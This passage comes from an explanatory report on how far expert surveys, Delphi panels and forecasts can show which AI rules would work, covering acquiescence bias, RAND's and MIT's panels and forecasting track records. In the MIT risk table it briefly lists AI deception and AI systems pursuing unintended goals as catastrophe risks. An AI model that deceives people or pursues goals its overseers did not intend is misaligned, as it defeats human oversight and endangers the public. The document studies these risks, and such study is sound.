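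The experts' rankings showed little agreement. If they had ordered the list at random, each remedy would have had a mean rank of about 3, and the actual means ran from 2.98 to 3.28. About 16 respondents (30 percent) ranked government regulation first, compared with 11 expected by chance, and 15 percent ranked it last. Media literacy came first for 26 percent and last for 24 percent.

If everyone had ranked all five remedies without ties, the five means would average exactly 3. But the lowest mean is 2.98 and the highest is 3.28, so their average must be at least 3.04. Some respondents must have skipped a remedy or used a rank twice, so small differences between the means are even less reliable.

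Loth and colleagues expected the experts to split into a camp that favoured technical fixes and a camp that favoured regulation, but found no such split. They interpret the answers as agreement that every remedy can help and disagreement about which should come first. That is plausible, but people with no real view about the order would produce much the same averages. The remedies are also so broad that two experts who ranked "government regulation" first may have had different rules in mind, such as a consent check on voice-cloning software, a ban on political deepfakes or a labelling rule.

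In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used the same two formats in a much larger public survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of invented approaches to regulating AI, picked one from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. The approaches varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international.

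In the ratings, even the less popular features scored above the midpoint. Lundgren and Tallberg interpret this as broad support for regulation, but people could also have been rating generously. The choices were more informative. People were 12 points more likely to pick an approach that put safety first than one that put innovation first, while the gaps on the other two features were only about 3 points. Choices also differed between countries. Brazilians, for example, slightly preferred leaving regulation to firms. But people had to pick one of each pair, so their choices can't show that they wanted either.

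The survey's headline finding of strong support for regulating AI came from a separate question, which asked people how far they agreed or disagreed that AI requires regulation. This format is the most open to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

### Do experts acquiesce less than the public?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving random halves of a group of AI governance experts opposite versions of a proposal. The indirect evidence is mixed.

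If acquiescence comes mainly from low effort and uncertainty, people who know a subject well should acquiesce less. *A Trade War With or Without Trump* (2022) offers some support. It predicted that well-informed people would notice when two wordings described the same thing. Its experiment on American trade disputes found that the effect of adding Trump's name depended on how much people knew.

But wording can strongly affect AI researchers' answers about their own subject. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023 and asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the sample was given three probabilities, including 50 percent, and named the year by which each would be reached. The other half was given particular years and estimated the probability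 for each. The 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. This is a large framing effect, not acquiescence.

Politicians and other political elites also seem to respond to survey experiments much as ordinary citizens do. In one comparison, only 19 of 162 differences between the two groups were statistically significant. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) re-examined that comparison in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. They caution that showing the groups respond alike takes more experiments in which the treatment has an effect, because a treatment that affects no one can't affect the groups differently.

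Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, can't account for most of the agreement in the GovAI survey, even though GovAI worded all 50 statements positively. In Krosnick's review, agreement was 14 points higher with agree/disagree questions than with forced-choice questions. Subtracting those 14 points would lower the survey's average agreement from 85 to 71 percent. The remaining agreement is more likely due to specialists finding the statements easy to approve of, and removing acquiescence would not fix that.

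### Better questions

Researchers who want to know whether experts think a rule will work can ask in several other ways.

| Format | Example for the voice-cloning rule |
|---|---|
| Reversed statement, shown to a random half | "Companies should be free to copy a voice without checking consent." |
| Tailored answers | "How much would a consent check reduce fraud losses: not at all, a little, or a lot?" |
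| Forced choice | "Which would reduce losses more, a consent check or a delay on suspicious transfers?" |
| Stated cost | "Would you support a consent check that turned away one honest customer in twenty?" |
| Decoy | "Companies should make customers tick a box promising not to commit fraud." |

Reversed statements let researchers measure acquiescence and correct for it, but they are awkward to write. Someone who disagrees that companies "should not check consent" may think the checks ought to be compulsory or merely that they are a good idea. Saris and colleagues found that people answer negative statements less reliably, and warn that mixing positive and negative statements only moves habitual agreers to the middle of the scale, where they may not belong. They prefer answer options tailored to each question. In a small expert survey of 51 people split into two groups, chance could produce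 a 20-point gap on any one statement, so researchers would have to average the gap over many statements to detect a bias of 5 or 10 points.

Forced choice deals with both acquiescence and generous marking, since nobody can put everything first. Krosnick reports that rankings are more reliable than ratings and that people make fewer mistakes with them, although they take longer and people enjoy them less. He also notes that ratings become as valid as rankings once researchers remove the people who give every item the same score, which is easy to do with an existing survey. A ranking puts one rule first even when all of them are useless, so it needs an option such as "none of these would reduce losses". Researchers should also shuffle the order, because people reading a list tend to favour the options near the top.

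Stating a drawback makes people weigh the proposal against something. Researchers can also give different groups drawbacks of different sizes to find the point at which support collapses. The Convention experiment is a warning, though, because a question that mentions only the drawback is as one-sided as one that mentions only the benefit. The question should include both, with numbers where possible.

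A decoy is a proposal that sounds sensible but that researchers have good reason to think is poor. The tick box in the table is one, because a fraudster would simply tick it. Decoys address the central weakness of endorsement surveys, because the share of experts who endorse them is an estimate of how often experts endorse rules that don't work, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If 85 percent of experts endorsed the consent check, that would be much stronger evidence that it works if only 20 percent endorsed the tick box than if 80 percent did.

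The evidence that people fall for decoys is indirect. Krosnick cites several studies in which people gave opinions about obscure or fictitious things, and did so less often when "no opinion" was an option. Experts in a small field may be harder to fool, and a single decoy proves little if they spot it. The hardest part is finding proposals that are known to be poor, since few AI rules have been in force long enough for anyone to show that they failed. Researchers could borrow plausible but ineffective rules from fields such as consumer protection or aviation, where evaluators have had decades to identify them.

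## Delphi panels

Members of a Delphi panel see one another's answers and reasons between rounds, so unlike experts answering a one-off survey, they can learn that a colleague has spotted a fatal flaw in the proposal. The answers are anonymous, so members can't simply defer to the most famous person on the panel, as they might in a meeting.

### The procedure

Organisers begin by recruiting people who know the subject, without trying to draw a representative sample. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts, researchers at MIT accepted anyone with two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. They emailed people from their own database, asked experts to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and accepted volunteers. They could track replies only for the database and the nominations, where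 163 of the 826 people invited (20 percent) completed the survey.

In the first round, panellists answer a questionnaire alone and explain their answers. Some organisers start with open questions instead and turn the replies into a list of items for the second round.

The organisers then summarise the answers and send them back. MIT's panellists received charts of how the ratings were spread, the anonymised written comments, and a summary of those comments. This step matters a lot because panellists never talk to each other and learn each other's views only from what the organisers pass on. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of an online forecasting textbook, notes that an effective facilitator can greatly raise a panel's chance of success.

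Panellists then answer the questions again and may change their answers. MIT's researchers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made leaving them unchanged the easiest option.

Organisers either fix the number of rounds at the start or stop once answers barely change between rounds. A panel can be stable without agreeing, for example if half its members support a rule, half oppose it and nobody changes position. MIT's researchers ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 panellists (79 percent) completed all three.

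Support for a proposal can rise during a Delphi study because opponents leave the panel. Suppose 12 of 20 panellists, or 60 percent, support a consent check for voice-cloning software. If 4 of the 8 opponents lose interest and leave, support rises to 75 percent although nobody has been persuaded.

Organisers also need a rule for what counts as consensus. MIT's panellists rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk on a five-point scale. The researchers declared a consensus when at least 90 percent of the ratings were within one point of the median (the middle rating) and more than 60 percent were exactly on it. Panellists reached consensus on 81 percent of the items with a median of 5, "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 percent of those with a median of 3. The researchers conclude that experts agree most about the extremes, but part of this pattern is arithmetic. A median of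 5 means that at least half the panel chose 5, while a median of 3 can occur when few people chose 3.

### Consensus panels and Policy Delphi panels

A conventional panel seeks agreement, or at least a group estimate. This makes sense when the question has a correct answer that nobody knows yet, such as how far a consent check would reduce fraud losses. In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi for questions that have no single correct answer, such as whether software companies, banks or customers should bear the cost of preventing voice-cloning fraud. Its organisers recruit people who are likely to disagree, usually ask how desirable each option is separately from how likely or feasible it is, and report the arguments on every side. They learn why the panellists disagree even if the panel never reaches agreement.

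A Policy Delphi report that quotes a level of "consensus" can mislead readers, because the figure may only describe where the answers happened to cluster, without any attempt to bring the panelists to agreement.

### RAND's panel on American rules

RAND ran the Delphi study that bears most directly on which AI rules to adopt. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the results. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, 24 experts based in the United States judged how desirable and how feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures were. The measures might give AI developers an incentive to make a catastrophe less likely.

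The panel was unsure whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible, and by the last round it had become more sceptical that most of them were feasible. It considered two categories the most promising: incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. It considered the stricter categories the least promising, including mandatory safety standards, government restrictions on particular actors, and mandatory audits. The panel also thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures in the next five to ten years.

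Romanosky and colleagues therefore advise decision makers to focus on measures that do not need federal action, such as state initiatives and voluntary action by industry. They also suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours to protect researchers who probe AI systems for flaws.

These results are more informative than those of the GovAI survey, in which all 50 practices had a positive mean rating. RAND's panellists were willing to be negative, so their relative enthusiasm for disclosure incentives carries some weight. But the panel had only 24 people, so each accounts for about 4 percentage points of any result.

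It is also unclear which link of the causal chain worried the panelists. A panelist may call mandatory standards infeasible because Congress will not pass them, because companies will evade them, or because nobody knows how to write them. Only the last two are reasons to think the standards would fail if adopted. Voluntary standards have an advantage when panelists compare feasibility because they need no legislation, but their weakness is compliance, since a company can drop them when they become expensive.

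The panel's timing may also have affected its answers. President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI the same day. Experts who grew more pessimistic about federal rules that winter may have been responding to the news as much as to one another's answers.

### MIT's forecast of what mitigation would achieve

MIT's researchers asked their panel to imagine the next five years under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are already doing and add no measures specifically against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

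For each scenario and each of 24 risks, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

This design is closer to a test of policy than to a survey of what people endorse. The first scenario is the counterfactual, and the difference in expected harm between the two scenarios is a forecast of how much harm policy would prevent.

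The panel expected mitigation to reduce the harm from all 24 risks. Its mean severity ratings fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The estimated probability of catastrophe fell most for some of the risks where it had started highest.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
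| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI systems pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Even with mitigation, panellists gave every risk at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and five risks stayed above 10 percent. The table includes three of these (dangerous capabilities, weapons and concentration of power). The other two were environmental harm and the combined risk of inequality and unemployment.

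The researchers did not tell the panel what the mitigations were. They kept the description short because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored the answers. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One panellist could have been thinking of mandatory safety tests and another of limits on chip sales, so the average is not a forecast for any one proposal that a legislature could adopt.

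The wording also influenced the direction of the result. Cost-effective efforts by governments and companies to address a risk do some good by definition, so panellists could hardly answer that they would achieve nothing. The fall in all 24 risks is therefore not evidence that mitigation works. The size of the fall is more informative, but it was similar across risks as different as cybercrime and loss of privacy, so panellists may have applied a general belief that sensible policy helps somewhat instead of considering each risk separately.

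The researchers give three possible reasons for the larger falls. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, mitigation may already be under way, or risks that start high may have more room to fall. The design can't distinguish between these explanations. The estimates are also too imprecise to rank the risks in the table. For example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the business-as-usual estimate is 12 to 22 percent for unsafe competition and 12 to 25 percent for concentration of power.

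The probabilities depend on where the researchers drew the line for catastrophe. They first set it at $10 billion of losses, then raised it to $100 billion because estimates already put the yearly damage from some risks above $10 billion, which left losses between the two figures without a category. The researchers also note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

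*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's web page on the study, says that experts "point to" three implications, including that AI needs enforced rules. The panel assigned high responsibility to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and some panellists commented that governments should step in. But the researchers did not ask the panel which rules would work, and they write in the paper that their data cannot clarify how best to hold each actor accountable. They suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable mitigations are.

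The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and reviewed its design, but did not influence how the data were collected or interpreted. Many of the panellists are also co-authors of the paper, including Elie Alhajjar, who helped run RAND's panel. Because Alhajjar worked on both studies, any agreement between them would not come from entirely separate groups.

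### The European panels

In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi on European AI governance, which they report in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve people answered both, so the panel had 29 members in all. The members were mostly academics, policymakers and people from think tanks and NGOs. Two people from industry answered the first round and one answered the second.

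Panellists rated how likely and how desirable various developments were, and the two ratings often differed. For example, 86 percent thought strong global AI governance by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28 percent thought it was likely. They also rated citizen panels and similar ways of involving the public in AI governance as much more desirable than likely. The researchers call this a "desirability-probability gap". A survey that asked only whether people agreed with a global treaty would not have shown this gap.

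Ojanen's team asked its panel what would keep the EU AI Act useful as the technology changed. Of six options, sufficient resources for enforcement authorities ranked first, with 84 percent of panellists considering them important. Regulatory sandboxes ranked last, at 50 percent. Panellists therefore saw weak implementation as the main threat to the Act and were less concerned about its wording.

Ojanen and colleagues departed from the usual procedure by letting new experts join in the second round and by showing panellists only general findings from the first. The second questionnaire asked different questions, so nobody could revise an answer, and the study cannot show whether experts converge after hearing one another. Its consensus levels describe a single set of answers to each question.

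Those levels are also generous. The researchers reported a high consensus when more than 80 percent of answers fell on two neighbouring points of the five-point scale, a medium one above 70 percent and a low one above 60 percent. They recorded a low consensus that strong global governance was "neutral to unlikely" because 68 percent chose one of those two points. Answers spread evenly over the scale would put 40 percent on any two neighbouring points.

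The European and American panels seem to disagree about voluntary measures. In the European panel, 80 percent opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, while RAND's panel ranked voluntary standards among the most promising options. Both could be right, since an American who expects nothing from Congress may see voluntary standards as the best option available, while a European who already has the AI Act may see them as a step backwards. But the makeup of the panels probably mattered too. Ojanen's team accept that having so few people from industry may have increased their panel's faith in formal regulation.

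An earlier panel tried to reach a consensus and failed. Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (*Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, 2023) ran three rounds between October 2019 and October 2020 to identify the most pressing ethical problems of AI and the best ways to address them. They invited 231 experts and received 41, 26 and 43 usable replies, so at least 17 people in the last round had given no usable reply in the second.

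The researchers began with open questions and used the answers to draw up a list of 52 possible measures. In the second round, panellists rated the measures on a five-point scale. The average ratings were 3.99 for desirability, 3.62 for feasibility and 3.21 for probability, the same pattern that Ojanen's team later found. Many of the measures scored too close together to rank. In the third round, panellists chose up to three priorities from the 15 highest-scoring measures, but no clear set of priorities emerged. The highest-rated proposals included education, investigative journalism and the exchange of good practice, but not legislation.

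Stahl and colleagues had expected at least some general agreement. They attribute its absence partly to the vagueness of "AI" as a category, and argue that the debate should focus on the wider systems in which people use the technology. The format may also be responsible, because panellists had already rated all 15 measures highly and then had to choose only three. As with the five remedies for disinformation, people can approve of everything on a list and still disagree about which items should come first.

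MIT's panel behaved similarly. When the researchers asked panellists for the three risks that worried them most, no more than 27 percent picked any one risk, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from random choice. Ojanen's team dropped ranking questions after the first round because panellists found them difficult and thought many options deserved equal rank. This is understandable, but those questions were the most likely to reveal disagreement. Citizen participation had come last in one of the rankings, although panellists had rated it highly desirable.

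### Does Delphi beat an average or a meeting?

Nobody can yet check whether RAND's panel or MIT's panel was right, but researchers have tested the method on questions with known answers. In the spring of 1968, RAND began a series of ten experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students gave some 13,000 answers to about 350 questions that an almanac could answer. More often than not, talking face to face made a group's estimates less accurate.

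Later researchers ran many more comparisons. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the studies that compared Delphi with other ways of combining judgments.

| Compared with | Delphi did better | Delphi did worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates that researchers pooled | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| An ordinary meeting | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

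Delphi's advantage over pooled estimates is unlikely to be luck. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win at least 12 of the 14 studies that had a winner only about 1 percent of the time. The evidence from comparisons with meetings is weaker, because a split of 5 to 1 or wider would occur by chance about 22 percent of the time. These calculations treat the studies as independent and equally good, and a count of wins does not measure the size of the improvement. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, such as a meeting in which people write down their estimates before anyone speaks.

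The comparison with pooled estimates matters most for AI governance because it is the closest to comparing a Delphi panel with an endorsement survey. It suggests that letting experts see one another's answers improves their estimates. But Rowe and Wright warn that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs from the original concept in important ways, so the results are hard to generalise. A student estimating the length of a river is answering a question with one correct answer, which another student may know, whereas no panellist knows how companies will respond to a rule that nobody has adopted.

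There is also little evidence about when the method works. According to *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, written to accompany the review, there are few validation studies, and they often don't describe the relevant conditions. This makes it difficult to identify which parts of the procedure improve accuracy.

### Information or conformity

Panellists' estimates can converge because they learn from each other or merely because they see the group's middle estimate. Suppose a Delphi panel is estimating how much a consent check would reduce fraud from cloned voices. One member investigates fraud for a bank and knows that most of the gangs already use free software from developers who would ignore the rule. If she explains this in the first round and the others lower their estimates in response, the panel has become better informed. But the others might also lower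 their estimates merely because they see that the middle estimate is lower than theirs, which would bring the panel closer to agreement without making it better informed.

In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman argued that the second process was common. He worked at RAND, where the method began, and wrote the critique for the US Air Force after examining about 150 Delphi studies. He described the panels' agreement as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also criticized the studies for asking vague questions, accepting snap judgments on complex issues and having no consistent definition of an expert. He found that expert and lay opinions were often indistinguishable. He advised governments and companies to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be sound.

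Sackman suggested that most Delphi results were unreliable but did not claim to prove it, and he did not systematically compare Delphi with competing methods. The later comparisons with pooled estimates count against his broadest conclusion. But he also held that the accuracy of a Delphi estimate is suspect as long as nobody can check the answers against an independent standard, and that objection still applies to every panel on AI rules.

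Researchers can give a panel false feedback to test whether its members change their ratings to conform or because they have learned something. Around 1970, the education researchers Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant tried this in a Delphi study on teacher training. They told panellists that the group had rated an item highly when it had actually rated it low. The panellists then rated it well above average. The false report contained no new argument for the item, so conformity is the natural explanation. This was only one item in one study, but questions about educational goals are more like AI policy questions than almanac questions are.

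MIT researchers say the Delphi method mitigates conformity and status effects. Anonymity helps with status, because a junior researcher can contradict a famous professor without knowing it. It helps less with conformity, since a panellist who learns that 80 percent of the others disagree with her may give way even without knowing their names.

It can be rational for a panellist to change her answer to match the majority's. If the others are as well informed as she is and reached their views independently, their agreement is a good reason to think that she has made a mistake. But it is an error for someone else to then count her new answer as additional evidence. Suppose 14 of 20 panellists support a rule in the first round and 18 support it in the last. If the four who changed sides did so only because they were in the minority, 90 percent support is no stronger evidence that the rule works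 than 70 percent was. It is stronger evidence if they changed sides because they had read a good argument.

When panellists only drift towards the middle, their answers bunch together but the median stays the same. RAND's panellists moved in one direction, becoming more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. This suggests that they were responding to arguments or events, and not merely to seeing the group's answers. It is not conclusive, because an initially sceptical majority can pull the average down without any new argument.

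Readers of a Delphi report should compare the first round with the last, check how many panellists dropped out in between, and look for the reasons panellists gave for changing their answers. If a report gives only the final percentages, it is safest to treat it as a survey of the people who finished.

Convergence is good evidence that the remaining panellists have few strong objections left after hearing one another's. It is worth more than a one-off endorsement because a flaw that one expert noticed has had a chance to change the others' minds. But it can't reveal a flaw that none of them noticed, and a panel with only one or two members from industry may overlook the problems that an engineer would raise. Panellists who still disagree after three rounds may be more useful to a legislature than the majority, if they explain why. For instance, officials could check the bank investigator's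 claim about free software before they vote on the consent rule.

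## How well experts predict which interventions work

Agreement among experts in a survey or Delphi panel is evidence of whether a rule will work only if experts can predict what works. Researchers have tested this by collecting forecasts of an experiment's results before the forecasters could know them. Most of these experiments tried to change individuals' behavior, not companies' responses to a law, so they are only indirect evidence of how well experts can predict the effects of AI rules.

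### Forecasting the results of experiments

In 2015 two economists paid 9,861 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Each worker saw one of 18 messages meant to motivate them, such as an offer of 10 cents for every 100 points or a comparison with other workers. The economists then showed 314 academics the average scores for three of the messages and asked them to forecast the other 15. The economists did not look at the full results until they had collected the forecasts.

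*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) reports that the 208 academics who gave complete forecasts did well as a group. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores (1 would be a perfect match). Only 4 percent of the individual academics were more accurate than that average.

| Forecast | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| One expert | 169 |
| Average of 5 experts | 114 |
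| Average of 20 experts | 99 |
| Average of all 208 | 93 |

Averaging experts' predictions cancels the mistakes that differ from person to person, but not the ones everybody shares, so the error hardly falls after the first twenty experts. A survey of 51 AI specialists is probably large enough for averaging, and adding 200 more people with the same assumptions would not improve it much.

Past accuracy was a better guide to who would forecast well than prestige. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and neither citations nor having published on the topic made a difference, though the academics had expected their most cited colleagues to do better. When DellaVigna and Pope used some of the forecasts to pick out the most accurate fifth of the students, those students beat the academics by 15 percent on the remaining forecasts. Selecting academics the same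 way helped less.

A legislature choosing between rules mostly needs to know which is better, and the academics were no more accurate on this than students or online workers. One person's ranking of the messages had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking, while the average forecast reached 0.83 for academics and 0.95 for online workers. If forecasts and results both follow a bell curve, a forecaster with a correlation of 0.4 picks the better of two messages about 64 percent of the time, and a correlation of 0.83 raises this to about 82 percent. One expert's preference then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and the academics' average forecast has one of about 4.5.

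DellaVigna and Pope caution that the task was artificial and that forecasters spent only a few minutes on it. They think experts might have an edge where institutional details matter, as in health insurance. AI rules involve many such details. But the academics had three real results to start from, and a person judging a new AI rule often has none.

Experts did worse in a much larger experiment. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) describes a trial of 54 four-week programmes to get people to the gym more often. It had 61,293 participants, with at least 455 in each group, according to *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don't Fall Into The Cynicism Trap* (Shaywitz, 2022). The best programme gave people a small reward for coming back after a missed workout. Researchers had asked more than 300 experts which programmes would work best, and the experts' predictions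 did not match the results, according to the Ventura Breeze, a Californian newspaper.

Only 45 percent of the programmes detectably raised weekly visits during the four weeks, by 9 to 27 percent, and 8 percent did so afterwards. The scientists presumably thought all their programmes were worth trying, so their approval was weak evidence that a programme would work. However, a trial with groups of this size could have missed small effects.

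The two experiments may have come out differently because the keyboard messages ranged from no bonus to a generous one, which made some differences easy to foresee. If several gym programmes had similar effects, nobody could have ranked them reliably, and chance would have influenced which came top. The 50 practices in the GovAI survey look more like the gym programmes, since most are sensible and nobody has measured their effects.

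The broadest test, *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects of many kinds, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the results quite well, but forecasters overestimated effects. Expertise in a field did not improve accuracy, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate. If this carries over to AI policy, a panel's ranking of several rules is more reliable than its estimate of how much any of them would achieve. Even an accurate forecast of a trial's effect may be too high for the full rule, because effects often shrink when a trial is scaled up.

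### Forecasting the pace of AI

How much harm there would be without a rule depends partly on what AI will be able to do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people, including specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. Both groups had given low probabilities to what happened in AI.

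| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. On climate technology, the forecasters overestimated progress instead. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

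Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. The institute found no link between accuracy on these questions and forecasters' views of long-term risk, so a reader can't yet use the track records to decide whom to believe about catastrophes.

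The institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel's near-term forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five.

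In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

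Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, scored its forecasts and others in October. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI researchers had underestimated it too. The worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. As recently as that summer, leading human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem within the year at 5 percent, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI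 Forecasting Agenda*.

Some people have done better. At the end of 2024, 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, forecast AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Their forecast of annual revenue for three leading AI companies was $16 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. They also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

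A few forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. One was *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. In February 2026 two of its writers estimated that progress had been 65 percent as fast as predicted, and they later revised this to about 75 percent (Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, explain the calculation). Todd found that company leaders had also been slightly too optimistic.

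Frequent scoring is a better way for a legislature to choose which forecasters to listen to than the results of the last two years, when the enthusiasts may have been right because progress happened to be fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, with a record of which kinds of forecaster do best. It cites forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023, in which machine-learning researchers improved by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

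### Rules with fixed thresholds or dates

An error about pace matters most when a rule has a fixed threshold or start date. Suppose that in December 2025 a legislature had relied on the panel's forecast and required security audits for any model that solved 33 percent of the programming problems. It would have expected to have until 2030 to train auditors, but the requirement would have applied within weeks, before any auditors were ready. If the legislature had instead set a 2030 start date, companies could have released such models for about four years without an audit.

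The consent rule for voice-cloning software could fail in the same way. Suppose the rule requires a voice's owner to read a random sentence aloud, and officials believe software will need five years to fake the reading convincingly. If software can do it in one year, fraudsters could then clone voices even if every company complies with the rule.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that governance systems are designed for gradual, predictable progress, so they are unprepared when experts underestimate it. Assuming rapid progress everywhere would also be a mistake. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, so a surprising test score does not always mean surprising harm. Legislators can check whether a rule would still work if AI reached the relevant ability three years earlier or later than expected, and let the regulator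 move the threshold if it would fail in either case.

### How much harm if the rule passes, and how much if not?

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if some other event occurs. For a rule, researchers ask how much harm there will be if it passes and how much if it does not. MIT's Delphi panel answered a question of this kind when it estimated harm with and without extra mitigation. The difference between the two answers can be a badly misleading estimate of the rule's effect when the rule would pass only in unusual circumstances.

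In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes an employee asking Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damages. The model's estimate was about 62 percent if the United States passed a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI before the end of 2026, and about 8 percent if it did not. The model put the chance of such a law at only 1.5 percent, and its explanation was that Congress would almost certainly pass one only after a shock that also made large damages likely. The gap between the two estimates therefore does not mean that a pause would make a disaster almost eight times as likely.

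A pause that reduces risk can produce almost the same forecasts, as an invented example shows. In it, 200 of 10,000 possible futures include a shock such as a serious AI accident.

| | Futures with a pause | Chance of a disaster | Futures without a pause | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a shock | 120 | 75% | 80 | 90% |
| No shock | 30 | 4% | 9,770 | 7% |
| All futures | 150 | 61% | 9,850 | 8% |

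The pause lowers the chance of a disaster whether or not there is a shock. It looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of the futures with a pause are ones in which something has already gone wrong. If Congress imposed the pause in all 10,000 futures, the chance of a disaster would be 5.4 percent, compared with 8.7 percent if it never did.

The error can also make a rule look more effective than it is. A country might pass a consent law for voice cloning because its banks and police are already working hard on fraud. Fraud losses would then be lower in countries with the law even if the law did nothing.

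Forecasters can reduce the problem by comparing only similar cases, as in the rows of the table. Alexander describes a version in which an AI system makes separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, then compares those that differ only in the policy. This would be tedious for people but easy for a machine. No study has yet shown how well the method works, and it fails if the forecaster leaves out an important circumstance.

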